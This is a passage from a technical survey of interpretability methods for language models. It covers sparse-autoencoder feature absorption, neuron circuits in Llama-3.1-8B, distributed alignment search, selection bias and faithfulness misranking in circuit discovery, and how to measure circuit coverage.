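On "short", the SAE reconstructs (1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w, which is exactly right for every value of δ. Absorption therefore costs nothing in accuracy. The average penalty, up to a constant, is

p(short) × (2 − δ) + p(other S words)

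which falls as δ rises. If "short" made up 5% of the inputs and other S words 20%, full absorption would cut the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25.

In the proof, the "short" feature's direction can grow longer as it absorbs s. Some SAEs keep every direction at length 1, so the feature would have to activate at √2 instead of 1. Absorption would then still lower the penalty, but only to about 0.27.

In practice, absorption is often partial. Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data and varied the strength of the general property. At full strength, the general feature still fired alongside the specific one, but its activation was 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the general property appeared alone. When the general property was at three quarters of its usual strength, the general feature did not fire. Absorption also appeared in SAEs that allow a fixed number of active features instead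 of using an explicit sparsity penalty, because it frees a place for another feature.

### Measuring absorption

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used the following rate:

absorption rate = absorbed words / words that the probe classifies correctly

They first had to separate absorption from feature splitting, in which several features each cover part of a class. In one SAE, for example, one feature fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". They counted an extra feature as part of a split if adding it to a k-sparse probe raised F1 by more than 0.03. A word was a candidate for absorption if none of the letter's features fired on it but the probe classified it correctly. It counted as absorbed if one other feature had an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than any other feature's, and that feature's direction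 was at least slightly aligned with the probe's.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others. The rate was higher in SAEs with more features and in SAEs that activate fewer features per token, but it showed no obvious pattern by layer. They plot the rates without giving an overall figure, and consider them underestimates because the measure ignores partial absorption and absorption by several features at once. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By that point, attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating anything at the word itself has little effect.

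Later work on new kinds of SAE has adopted first-letter spelling as a test. *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to learn hierarchies of features directly, also measures how similar the features' directions are. This is a sensible addition because an SAE could avoid absorption but still have several features that represent the same information, which high similarity suggests.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts and compares SAEs at matched levels of sparsity. Without this matching, an SAE could reduce absorption just by activating more features. One of the paper's two measures includes partial absorption. Both measures project features onto the probe's direction and use no ablation, so they show where the SAE stores the letter but not whether the model uses it. Their figures therefore aren't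 directly comparable with the original rates.

### The "say a capital" neurons

Researchers can avoid absorption by an SAE by tracing circuits through neurons instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's output, after its last set of weights has mixed the neurons together. Reading each neuron's activation before this mixing made circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller.

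The attribution method, RelP, multiplies activations by gradients, much as edge attribution patching does. But it computes the gradients in a simplified copy of the model, where each nonlinear step is replaced with multiplication by a fixed factor, the one that step applied to the current input. RelP also needs a correction for Llama's neurons, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If these are 2x and 3x, the neuron's value is 6x², but x times the gradient is 12x², twice that value. RelP halves the gradient at these points so that the contributions add up to the right total.

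About 200 neurons selected with RelP gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences. RelP needs one backward pass, while the method it replaced needed ten. Its advantage may be limited to small components, because its average score tied with edge attribution patching on MIB's circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs.

Arora and colleagues then asked the instruction-tuned version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Tracing this question gave them 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

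They tested each group by steering, which here means multiplying its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer.

The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model in 2025, which Arora and colleagues call striking. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arora and colleagues already knew the categories when they chose the 23 neurons by hand. Their search was causal, but picking 9% of its results for their readable descriptions reintroduces the selection bias that a causal search avoids. The steering is better evidence, and steering random groups from the other 234 neurons would strengthen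 it.

They moved from a single prompt to 50 questions about different cities, multiplying the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group by values from 0 to 2. Steering this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

This single neuron comes close to being a causal detector for the whole class. But the questions all ask for a state capital in the same style. The results show that the neuron matters for this class, but not whether steering it would also disrupt a question about the state's largest city, or whether it plays the same role for the capitals of countries.

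### Scoring neurons against a labelled class

The closest published equivalent to the full procedure is a scoring step that Arora and colleagues used in three further case studies. They label every prompt, for example by the last digit of an addition problem's answer. They then compute an AUC for each neuron, which here is the probability that the neuron's attribution is higher on a random member of the class than on a random non-member. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means the neuron reliably contributes less to the output on members. Attribution estimates a neuron's effect on the output, so a neuron that responds to the class without affecting the answer won't score well.

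On 10,000 addition problems, at least one neuron detected each possible last digit of the answer with an AUC above 0.9. The best neuron for answers ending in 1 reached 0.999. On average, it accounted for 2.40% of the output on those problems and 0.04% on the others. Its automatic description mentions only the word "and" before lists, so a search by description would have missed it. Neurons like these are consistent with the partial rules in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*.

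Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that track the remainder when the answer is divided by other numbers. Remainders after division by 3 or 7 are of little use for adding in base 10, so these classes serve as negative controls. For 3, 7 and 9, the AUCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance. Among the numbers from 2 to 9, only 2 and 5 had their own neurons with strong scores, and the answer's last digit determines both of those remainders.

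The evidence is weaker where there are few prompts. A study of antonyms used 54 prompts, covering six words in nine languages, so each word had nine prompts in its class and 45 outside it. With so few prompts, a neuron unrelated to a word would score above 0.8 or below 0.2 about 0.5% of the time, or roughly ten times in a search of 2,000 neurons. Many of the listed neurons contribute almost nothing outside their class, which is unlikely to happen by chance, but others are less clear. Scoring the neurons on new words or languages would help show which ones were selected by chance.

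Before the scoring, Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand because these were active on every dataset and seemed to carry nothing specific to a task. Seven of the 12 nevertheless appear in their results for a task in which the model guesses a user's gender. Six of these had AUCs below 0.05 for non-binary users. Each accounted for 6% to 10% of the output on those prompts and 10% to 14% on the others. The reason may be trivial, such as a difference in prompt length. Still, how much an always-active neuron contributes can vary with the class, and removing such neurons by hand hides this.

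Two later methods group neurons automatically instead of by hand. *ADAG* (2026), by the same four researchers, groups neurons that have similar inputs and similar effects on the output. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model group the neurons' written descriptions, at a cost of 3 to 6 cents for a circuit of about 80 nodes. This second method is simple, but it would probably not group the "and" neuron with the others that handle last digits. The paper treats circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses, which is appropriate for groups that nobody has yet tested by intervention.

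### Learning a direction for a variable

A detector can use components other than neurons or SAE features. For example, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one or more new directions for a variable that the researcher names in advance, such as a word's first letter.

DAS trains on pairs of inputs. Suppose the first word is "dog" and the second is "short". The method takes the model's activation vector for each word and changes the first so that it matches the second along a direction r of length 1:

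new vector = h(dog) + [r·h(short) − r·h(dog)] r

If h(dog) is (3, 1), h(short) is (1, 5) and r is (0.6, 0.8), the components of the two vectors along r are 2.6 and 4.6. The difference is 2, so DAS adds 2r to h(dog), which gives (4.2, 2.6). This raises the component along r to 4.6 and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. The rest of the model runs on the new vector. If r carries only the first letter, the model should answer "S" but otherwise process the word as "dog". Gradient descent adjusts r over many pairs to make the expected answer more likely, while the model's weights stay fixed.

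Absorption is much less of a problem with DAS, which searches the model's activations directly. An SAE may split the S direction between a general feature and one for "short", but the activations contain that direction for "short" as well as for other S words.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with other ways of dividing up a model's activations. In their benchmark, a method has to locate a variable inside the model, such as the carried 1 in 12 + 9. It succeeds if changing the part of the activations it found affects the output as changing the variable would. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than neurons.

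DAS had an advantage because it learns from labelled examples of the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores, while SAEs learn only to reconstruct activations. It is more surprising that SAE features only tied with neurons, since SAEs are meant to improve on them. But "neurons" here means the individual coordinates of any activation vector, so the result doesn't directly test the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues used, which may be better units than arbitrary coordinates.

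### When the researcher chooses the class

Starting from a class of inputs removes the bias towards clean components, but the researcher still decides what to look for, as they do when choosing a task. Researchers will tend to choose classes that have names, like first letters and capitals, whether or not the model divides its inputs that way.

One check is to run the same search on placebo classes, such as numbers with the same remainder after division by 3. This shows how good a detector the search can produce for a class that there is no reason to expect the model to represent. Researchers should also report how many classes they tried, since the best of 50 will look better than a typical one.

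Researchers can also change the boundary of the class to test whether they have described it correctly. If a detector for words that start with S works equally well for words that start with an "s" sound, including "cider" but not "sugar", then spelling may be the wrong description. Scoring each subgroup separately also helps, because a recall of 80% could mean that the detector misses a fifth of the words at random or that it misses every capitalised one. Another check is to group prompts by the mechanism the model seems to use and compare those groups with the class.

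More open-ended searches still have some selection bias. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a trial that annotated circuits for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts without naming a class first, but then filtered them for interesting or surprising behaviour. Mueller and colleagues chose two well-studied tasks and two with little or no prior study, partly to see whether earlier progress extends beyond familiar tasks.

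### When the model doesn't use the detector

A supervised search can also find something that predicts the class, or even controls the output, without being part of the model's normal computation. A probe, for example, can detect information that later layers don't use. Testing with an intervention reduces this risk, but a direction trained to pass an intervention test can still be misleading.

Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 for members of the class and −1 for non-members, but no later layer uses it. The second controls the output but is always 0 on real inputs, so the model does not use the class. Suppose we then patch a member, (1, 0), into a non-member, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction r = (1, 1)/√2. The two differ by √2 along r, so the patch adds (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes as if the model used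 the class.

Testing on held-out words wouldn't reveal this, because the patch works equally well on all of them. A better check is to split the direction into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, and patch each separately. In the toy case neither part has any effect alone, which shows that the detector is an artefact. Chanin and colleagues did a similar check on "short". They removed the S direction from feature 1085 and found that the rest had no significant effect.

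Running the same search where it should fail also helps. If DAS can find a direction for randomly assigned classes that works on held-out words, or can do as well in an untrained copy of the network, its success in the real model is weak evidence that the model uses the direction it found. The researcher can also check unmodified runs in which the model gives the wrong first letter. If the model uses the detector, the detector should often show the wrong letter too.

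## Choosing between candidate circuits

A search usually produces more than one candidate circuit, because changing the random seed, threshold or sample of prompts changes the result. Researchers then choose which circuit to report, usually the smallest, the easiest to read or the one with the highest faithfulness. This second round of selection can bias the conclusion even if the search itself did not select for purity.

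### Averaging over prompts

Some of this selection happens before any candidate circuits exist. Most searches score each component or connection on every prompt, then rank them by average score. Suppose component R has an effect of 1 on 5% of prompts and no effect on the rest, while component E has an effect of 0.1 on every prompt. R averages 0.05 and E averages 0.1, so E ranks higher, even though R's effect is ten times as large as E's on the prompts where R has any effect.

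Faithfulness is also an average, so it is unlikely to reveal that R is missing. If a circuit without R fails completely on 5% of prompts and is perfect on the others, its faithfulness is still about 0.95.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested what happens when one dataset contains two mechanisms. One of its mixtures combined addition problems with prompts that say which object is in which box and then leave the model to name the object in one of them. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with circuits that keep 5% of the model's connections:

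| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means the circuit did worse than the model with every component ablated. The circuit from the mixture is mostly two circuits combined, but a researcher could not tell this from its faithfulness scores, and it looks like a single mechanism that handles both tasks. Of its connections, 55% are shared with only the box circuit, 15% with only the addition circuit and 28% with both.

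These scores came from a more accurate version of edge attribution patching. With the plain version, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on boxes. So the more accurate version merged the two mechanisms, while the plain version mostly lost the one for boxes.

The share of prompts that use a mechanism also matters. In GPT-2 small, the researchers mixed Mary and John sentences with prompts that repeat a sequence of names. When the Mary and John sentences made up 30% of the data, the resulting circuit was 88% as faithful on them as a circuit found on those sentences alone. At 40%, the two circuits were about equally faithful. The researchers varied the share in steps of 10 percentage points, so they did not test a mechanism as rare as R.

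### Grouping prompts before the search

A single task can also involve more than one mechanism. The same researchers built 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the Mary and John sentence. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it stayed faithful on other variants of the same task. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each circuit was faithful on the other variant. Only one circuit was in 86 pairs, and neither was in 7. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth box.

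A transfer counted as a failure if the loss of faithfulness was larger than chance variation in the test prompts could explain. This criterion doesn't account for how much repeating the search on new prompts would change the circuit. Some of the 86 one-way results may therefore come from an unlucky search rather than a difference in mechanism.

Their proposed method, Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD), groups the prompts before searching for circuits. The version they tested works as follows:

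1. Score every connection on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that holds 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each prompt's pattern of marks into 20 numbers.
4. Use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

If clustering put the prompts that use R in their own group, R would average 1 there instead of 0.05. But the clustering compares patterns over thousands or even a million connections, so it could still miss a rare mechanism that involves only a few of them.

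The method separated different tasks well. Given a mixture of Mary and John sentences and repeated sequences, it formed seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. It also did fairly well on the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred. At least 87% of those prompts were in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment.

The researchers also searched for circuits in randomly chosen groups, which shows how much structure comes from splitting the data at all. The DCD circuits divided clearly for four of the seven pairs, with different circuits covering different variants, while random groups showed a boundary for two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, DCD was not consistently better than random grouping. Within tasks, the researchers also helped DCD by setting the number of groups after its automatic choice produced too many.

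Grouping prompts can separate two different mechanisms, but it can also split a single mechanism across groups. In GPT-2 small, DCD put the repeated-sequence prompts into three groups, even though the circuits for every variant of that task transferred to the other variants. The researchers treat the groups only as hypotheses about mechanisms. This seems right because circuits that look different can do the same thing.

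### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this with a simple copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model has to predict D. They made prompts from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control set that sampled words at their natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using new prompts each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

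Repeated searches on the same frequency band often found circuits with little in common. The overlap (connections in both circuits divided by connections in at least one) averaged 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. The overlap between circuits from different bands was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower. In the largest model, nearly all of the difference between circuits from different bands therefore also appears when the band stays the same. Someone who ran the search only once per band in that model would see an overlap of about 0.37 and might take it as evidence that rare words have their own circuit.

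The circuits from repeated runs also performed almost identically. On test prompts from another run on the same band, their accuracy was 99% to 102% of what it was on their own run's prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections that ACDC had found for only one condition, added them to the core of connections found in all five, and measured the gain in accuracy. Specialised connections should help mainly in the condition they came from, but the average gain in other conditions was 81% to 97% as large. The researchers call this "phantom specialization", meaning the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in function.

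The circuits differed in how well they worked on words from other frequency bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the components of the common-word circuits. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the gap reversed in four of the five models.

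A failure to find specialisation is informative only if the tests could have detected it. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21 in these models, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect strong specialisation in small models trained to have it, but they might not detect weaker specialisation in an ordinary language model.

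These findings are compatible with those of the DCD study. Asking about a different box or adding a person can change what the model has to compute, while using a rarer word mostly doesn't. Both studies also suggest that overlap is a poor way to tell whether two circuits use the same mechanism. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts gives a much clearer answer. In the DCD study, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transferred and 0.54 for pairs where both did. In the largest Pythia model, circuits with even less overlap worked about equally well.

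Redundancy is a likely reason why repeated searches differ, since small differences between prompts can determine which input ACDC keeps when it reaches an OR gate. Ablating the alternatives together would help show whether the model has several working routes.

### Scoring the connections that the search selected

Suppose a circuit includes an attention head because of its connection to one neuron, but the head also feeds 50 other components. An edge-level test preserves only the selected connection, while a source-level test also preserves the 50 that the search did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues say most circuit studies use source-level tests.

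The core of connections that ACDC found in all five conditions was more accurate under the source-level test than under the edge-level test in all five models, by between 22 and 85 percentage points. In the largest model, the core's accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level.

These figures describe the shared core, which is deliberately incomplete. In the largest model, the full circuits already reached about 88% at edge level, so a source-level test could have added at most 12 points. A source-level test can therefore inflate the score most when a circuit has large gaps, which is when the researcher most needs the test to reveal them.

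A source-level score is reasonable evidence that a set of components can do the task. But if the researcher claims that the specific connections in a diagram are enough, the edge-level score is the relevant one.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Even with the connections treated correctly, the candidate with the highest faithfulness score may not be the best. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four search methods 30 times each on four tasks, including the Mary and John sentence. They made all the circuits for a task the same size and compared pairs from the same method.

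They scored faithfulness with KL divergence on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. (For the task of completing a range of years, they instead counted valid answers.) They call a pair misranked if faithfulness prefers the circuit that did worse on the second measure. These are the results when activations from other prompts replace everything outside the circuit:

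| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 13.2% | 2.0 points |
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points |

Misranking is common, but the average loss is small. Each circuit ran on the 100 test prompts three times with different replacement activations, so on tasks with one answer per prompt, a loss of 1 point is a difference of three answers out of 300. Some of these differences are probably noise. If two circuits are equally good but one does slightly better by chance, choosing by faithfulness will pick the one that did worse about half the time. The published misranking rates include such pairs because Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference.

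They made 15,948 comparisons on these tasks, covering three kinds of ablation. In 144 of them, or just under 1%, three different faithfulness measures all gave a higher score to a circuit that was at least 5 points worse. The choice of ablation made a large difference. When zeros replaced the activations outside the circuit, ranking by faithfulness put 42.9% of the learned-mask pairs in the wrong order, with an average loss of 11.8 points.

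The two measures can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 95% and 5%. The first circuit has a KL divergence of 0.007 but produces the wrong name, while the second produces the right name with a KL divergence of 0.69. The better choice depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the model's answer or its uncertainty.

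Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a difference of at least 0.5 points. For each pair, they restored the normal activations on some of the connections outside the circuits and checked whether the better circuit now scored as more faithful. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair and confirmed any success on new prompts. Restoring the activations reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs.

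The result shows that the replacements can determine which circuit ranks higher. A comparison group of correctly ranked pairs would make it more convincing. If 50 attempts could also overturn almost any correct ranking, the rankings would be fragile in general, and the experiment would be weaker evidence of a preference for worse circuits.

The second measure also replaces activations outside the circuit, so it has its own context distortion. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. Their study shows that two reasonable scores often disagree, but it can't show which circuit is closer to how the model works.

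### Training a network to have readable circuits

Researchers also choose circuits because they are easy to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) went further and trained models to have readable circuits from the start.

They trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

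To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that turns nodes on or off. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Nodes that are off are fixed at their average activation over the training text. Training rewards good performance on the task and applies the usual penalty for each node left on.

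These circuits were about 16 times smaller, on average across the tasks, than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, which gives the matching closing mark.

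A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head estimates nesting depth by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should close a long nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and found that the unpruned model did make mistakes on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

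The researchers selected these examples in several steps. They chose simple tasks, pruned for the smallest circuit that did each task well enough, and then interpreted circuits for three tasks that they chose for their apparent simplicity. They also removed some leftover nodes by hand. The average reduction in size covers all 20 tasks, so it doesn't depend on which three they interpreted, but the claim that people can fully understand the circuits is based on those three.

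### Readable circuits can still be unfaithful

The pruning method rewards a circuit for correct answers, whether or not it works in the same way as the full model. Suppose a pair of neurons pushes the output strongly towards the right answer, but in a normal run other neurons cancel most of that effect, and the answer comes mainly from 40 weaker neurons. Pruning could keep the pair and remove both the neurons that cancel it and the 40 weaker ones. The resulting circuit would be small, readable and accurate, but it would describe only a minor part of how the model normally answers.

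Gao and colleagues also tested the circuits in the other direction by ablating only their nodes, which severely damaged performance. The nodes are therefore probably relevant. But this result doesn't show that they play the same role in the full model as in the pruned one, because removing an important node can damage performance whatever its role.

The experiment with long lists is better evidence. The researchers used the circuit to predict an error, then found that error in the full model. They would have been unlikely to predict it correctly from a circuit unrelated to the model's real computation. The evidence is still indirect, since other ways of estimating depth might also fail on long lists.

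A more direct test would compare each node's activation in the pruned circuit with its activation in the full model on the same prompt. If the neuron for double quotation marks has very different values in the two runs, the circuit isn't reproducing the model's computation, even when it gives the same answer. Researchers could also run the full model on a single-quote and a double-quote prompt, swap the neuron's activation between them, and see whether the closing mark changes.

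These results also come from networks that were selected for readability. Gao and colleagues say such sparse models are very inefficient to train and unlikely to match the most capable models. They trained some sparse models alongside ordinary ones and learned mappings between the two sets of activations, but they call those results preliminary. A readable circuit in a sparse model is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary model does the same task in a similarly simple way.

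### Checking the selected circuit

The highest-scoring of many candidate circuits looks better than it is, as do components chosen for their large effects. Suppose 30 circuits all have a true faithfulness of 0.80, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 30 scores will average about 0.86. Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes this bias, so its expected score is 0.80, provided the new prompts weren't used to choose the circuit, its size or the threshold.

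Repeating the search shows which connections are stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running it at least three times on new samples, or five times for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. If each run has a 90% chance of finding a connection, there is a 97% chance that at least two of three runs will find it. That falls to 10% if each run has only a 20% chance.

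This rule can fail when a model has several interchangeable routes. If each run finds one of three routes at random, there is a 22% chance that three runs find three different ones, and the rule then removes them all. Requiring a connection to appear every time is worse. In the largest Pythia model, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, whereas those found in at least three recovered almost all of it. Researchers should therefore retest the combined circuit and record the alternatives. Repetition also takes a lot of computing time, as the 75 Pythia circuits took about 736 GPU hours.

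Another check is to run the same search on a randomised network. This gives the search the same chance to find something that works, even though training has not produced any mechanism to find. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead compared each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit did better. This is a weaker test, because random connections often don't join up and have not been optimised for the task.

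Pruning a copy of the model with shuffled weights is an especially useful control for learned masks, because a mask can select from so many possible circuits. There are about 2 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 12 nodes from 100,000. In the string task, the prompts differ only in the opening quotation mark, so any route that carries a trace of that mark to the end of the string could be enough to tell the answers apart. If pruning the shuffled model produces an equally small and accurate circuit, then size and accuracy are poor evidence that the original circuit reflects something the model learned.

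The comparison should use accuracy or loss on the task, not a faithfulness score scaled by the gap between the full model and the fully ablated one. A randomised network usually can't do the task, so this gap is close to zero and the score becomes meaningless. The DCD researchers had this problem in a trained model with one variant of the box task, and excluded the only pair that involved that variant.

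Finally, researchers should report every candidate, including the rejected ones. On the acronym task used by Geng and colleagues, circuits from learned masks matched the full model's answers 33% of the time on average, while those from the other three methods averaged 83% to 86%. A paper that showed only the best circuit would hide how much the result depended on the method. If researchers claim that circuits are readable, they should also report how many they tried to interpret and how many attempts failed. Gao and colleagues published the pruned circuits for all their sparse models, so other researchers can try to interpret circuits for the tasks that Gao and colleagues did not choose.

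## Measuring how much of the model's behaviour the circuits cover

A circuit can pass every test and still account for very little of what the model does. Coverage is the share of a specified total that the discovered circuits account for. Researchers have used several totals, so coverage figures are often not comparable.

### Four kinds of coverage

| What the researcher counts | Formula | The figure can be high even if |
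|---|---|---|
| Prompts | prompts on which at least one circuit passes the tests / prompts sampled | the circuits explain only a small part of each prediction |
| Behaviours | behaviours with an accepted circuit / behaviours on the list | the list leaves out the hard behaviours |
| Components | components with a tested role / components in the model | the same components also do other things |
| Causal effect | (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) | the behaviour survives when the circuit is removed |

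The last formula is the faithfulness score that Marks and colleagues use. Here m is average performance on the task, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated.

The share of a model's behaviours that circuits cover depends on which behaviours researchers choose to count. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits for three of the 20 tasks they gave their weight-sparse transformers, or 15%. Leaving out ten of the other tasks would double that share with no more circuits interpreted.

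The share of a model's components that a circuit covers depends on which components count. The 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit are 18% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but 0.07% of its components if its 36,864 MLP neurons count too. A head that copies names in these sentences may also do something else in other text, so finding one role doesn't show that the head is fully explained.

Coverage of causal effect depends on what m measures. In the verb-agreement task, m compares the singular verb with the plural one, so even a circuit with a perfect score would explain only what makes the model favour one form over the other, not what makes it predict a verb there. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, so the scores provide no evidence about that part. They left it out because early components tend to respond to specific words, and the test sentences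 used different words.

### Overlap and chance

Suppose a researcher tests two detectors on 200 prompts. One explains 60 prompts and the other explains 50, including 40 that the first also explains. Together they cover 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 prompts, or 35%. Adding the two figures without subtracting the overlap would give 110 prompts, or 55%.

The credit each detector gets depends on which one is counted first. The larger one adds 60 prompts if it is counted first and 50 if it is counted second. For the smaller one, the numbers are 20 and 10.

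The detectors may also explain some of the 70 prompts by chance. The researcher can find out how many by running the same tests on matched random sets of components. If two random sets together explain 12 prompts (6%), the detectors' coverage is 29 percentage points above chance.

There should be as many random sets as detectors, because the share of prompts covered by chance grows with each added set. If 1,000 random sets each passed on one prompt in 1,000, independently of each other, together they would cover 63% of all prompts.

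### Searching for groups of neurons without naming a behaviour

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by Shilov, Fel and colleagues, measured prompt coverage on about nine million prompts. The researchers searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together on many prompts, without deciding beforehand what the groups should do.

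They began with another 10 million prompts, half from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text. For each prompt, they took the model's top prediction for the next token and scored every MLP neuron at the last position:

score = |activation × gradient of the top prediction's log probability|

The method kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, then connected pairs that appeared together more often than chance would predict, with a threshold of eight standard deviations. Two neurons that are each selected on 1% of the prompts would share about 1,000 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32, so they would need to share about 1,250 to be connected.

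A clustering algorithm then divided the resulting network of neurons into groups, which the researchers call communities. The algorithm has a resolution setting that determines whether it finds a few large groups or many small ones. No single setting suits every mechanism, so the researchers used six and pooled the results, keeping communities of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

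A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests on the same set of layers:

| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the tested layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | Everything except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the model was certain of its next token, a divergence of 0.7 means the ablation cut that token's probability to about 50%, and 0.2 means it cut the probability to about 82%.

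If a layer contributes nothing to a prediction, a researcher can remove nearly all of it without changing the output, so any neurons left in place will look sufficient. The test of layer necessity rules this out by requiring that removing the whole layer damages the prediction.

The researchers tried every run of consecutive entries in a community's list of layers, and a pass on any of them counted. A community with neurons in six layers therefore has 21 chances to pass on each prompt, which makes the random baseline especially important.

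### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, which make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts that end in "an" and removed the six neurons. The median KL divergence was 4.99, whereas removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little.

They then removed all the MLP neurons in those six layers except the six neurons and four always-on neurons. With ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers left, the median divergence was only 0.053.

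Removing all the neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, lower than the median from removing only the community. The remaining neurons apparently make the prediction worse when the community is missing.

The six neurons are also partly redundant. With only the community and the always-on neurons active, removing any one of the six left the average divergence at 0.06 to 0.07. Two of them alone did about as well as all six. From the same evidence, one could therefore count either six neurons or two as components with a known role in this behaviour.

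Redundancy varies between communities. In one community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How the published shares fit together

Shilov and colleagues report several coverage figures, which use different limits on the communities:

| Resolutions | Largest community allowed | Layers one community must explain | Prompts explained |
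|---|---|---|---|
| Best single one | 128 neurons | At least 1 | 5.7% |
| All six | 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| All six | 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
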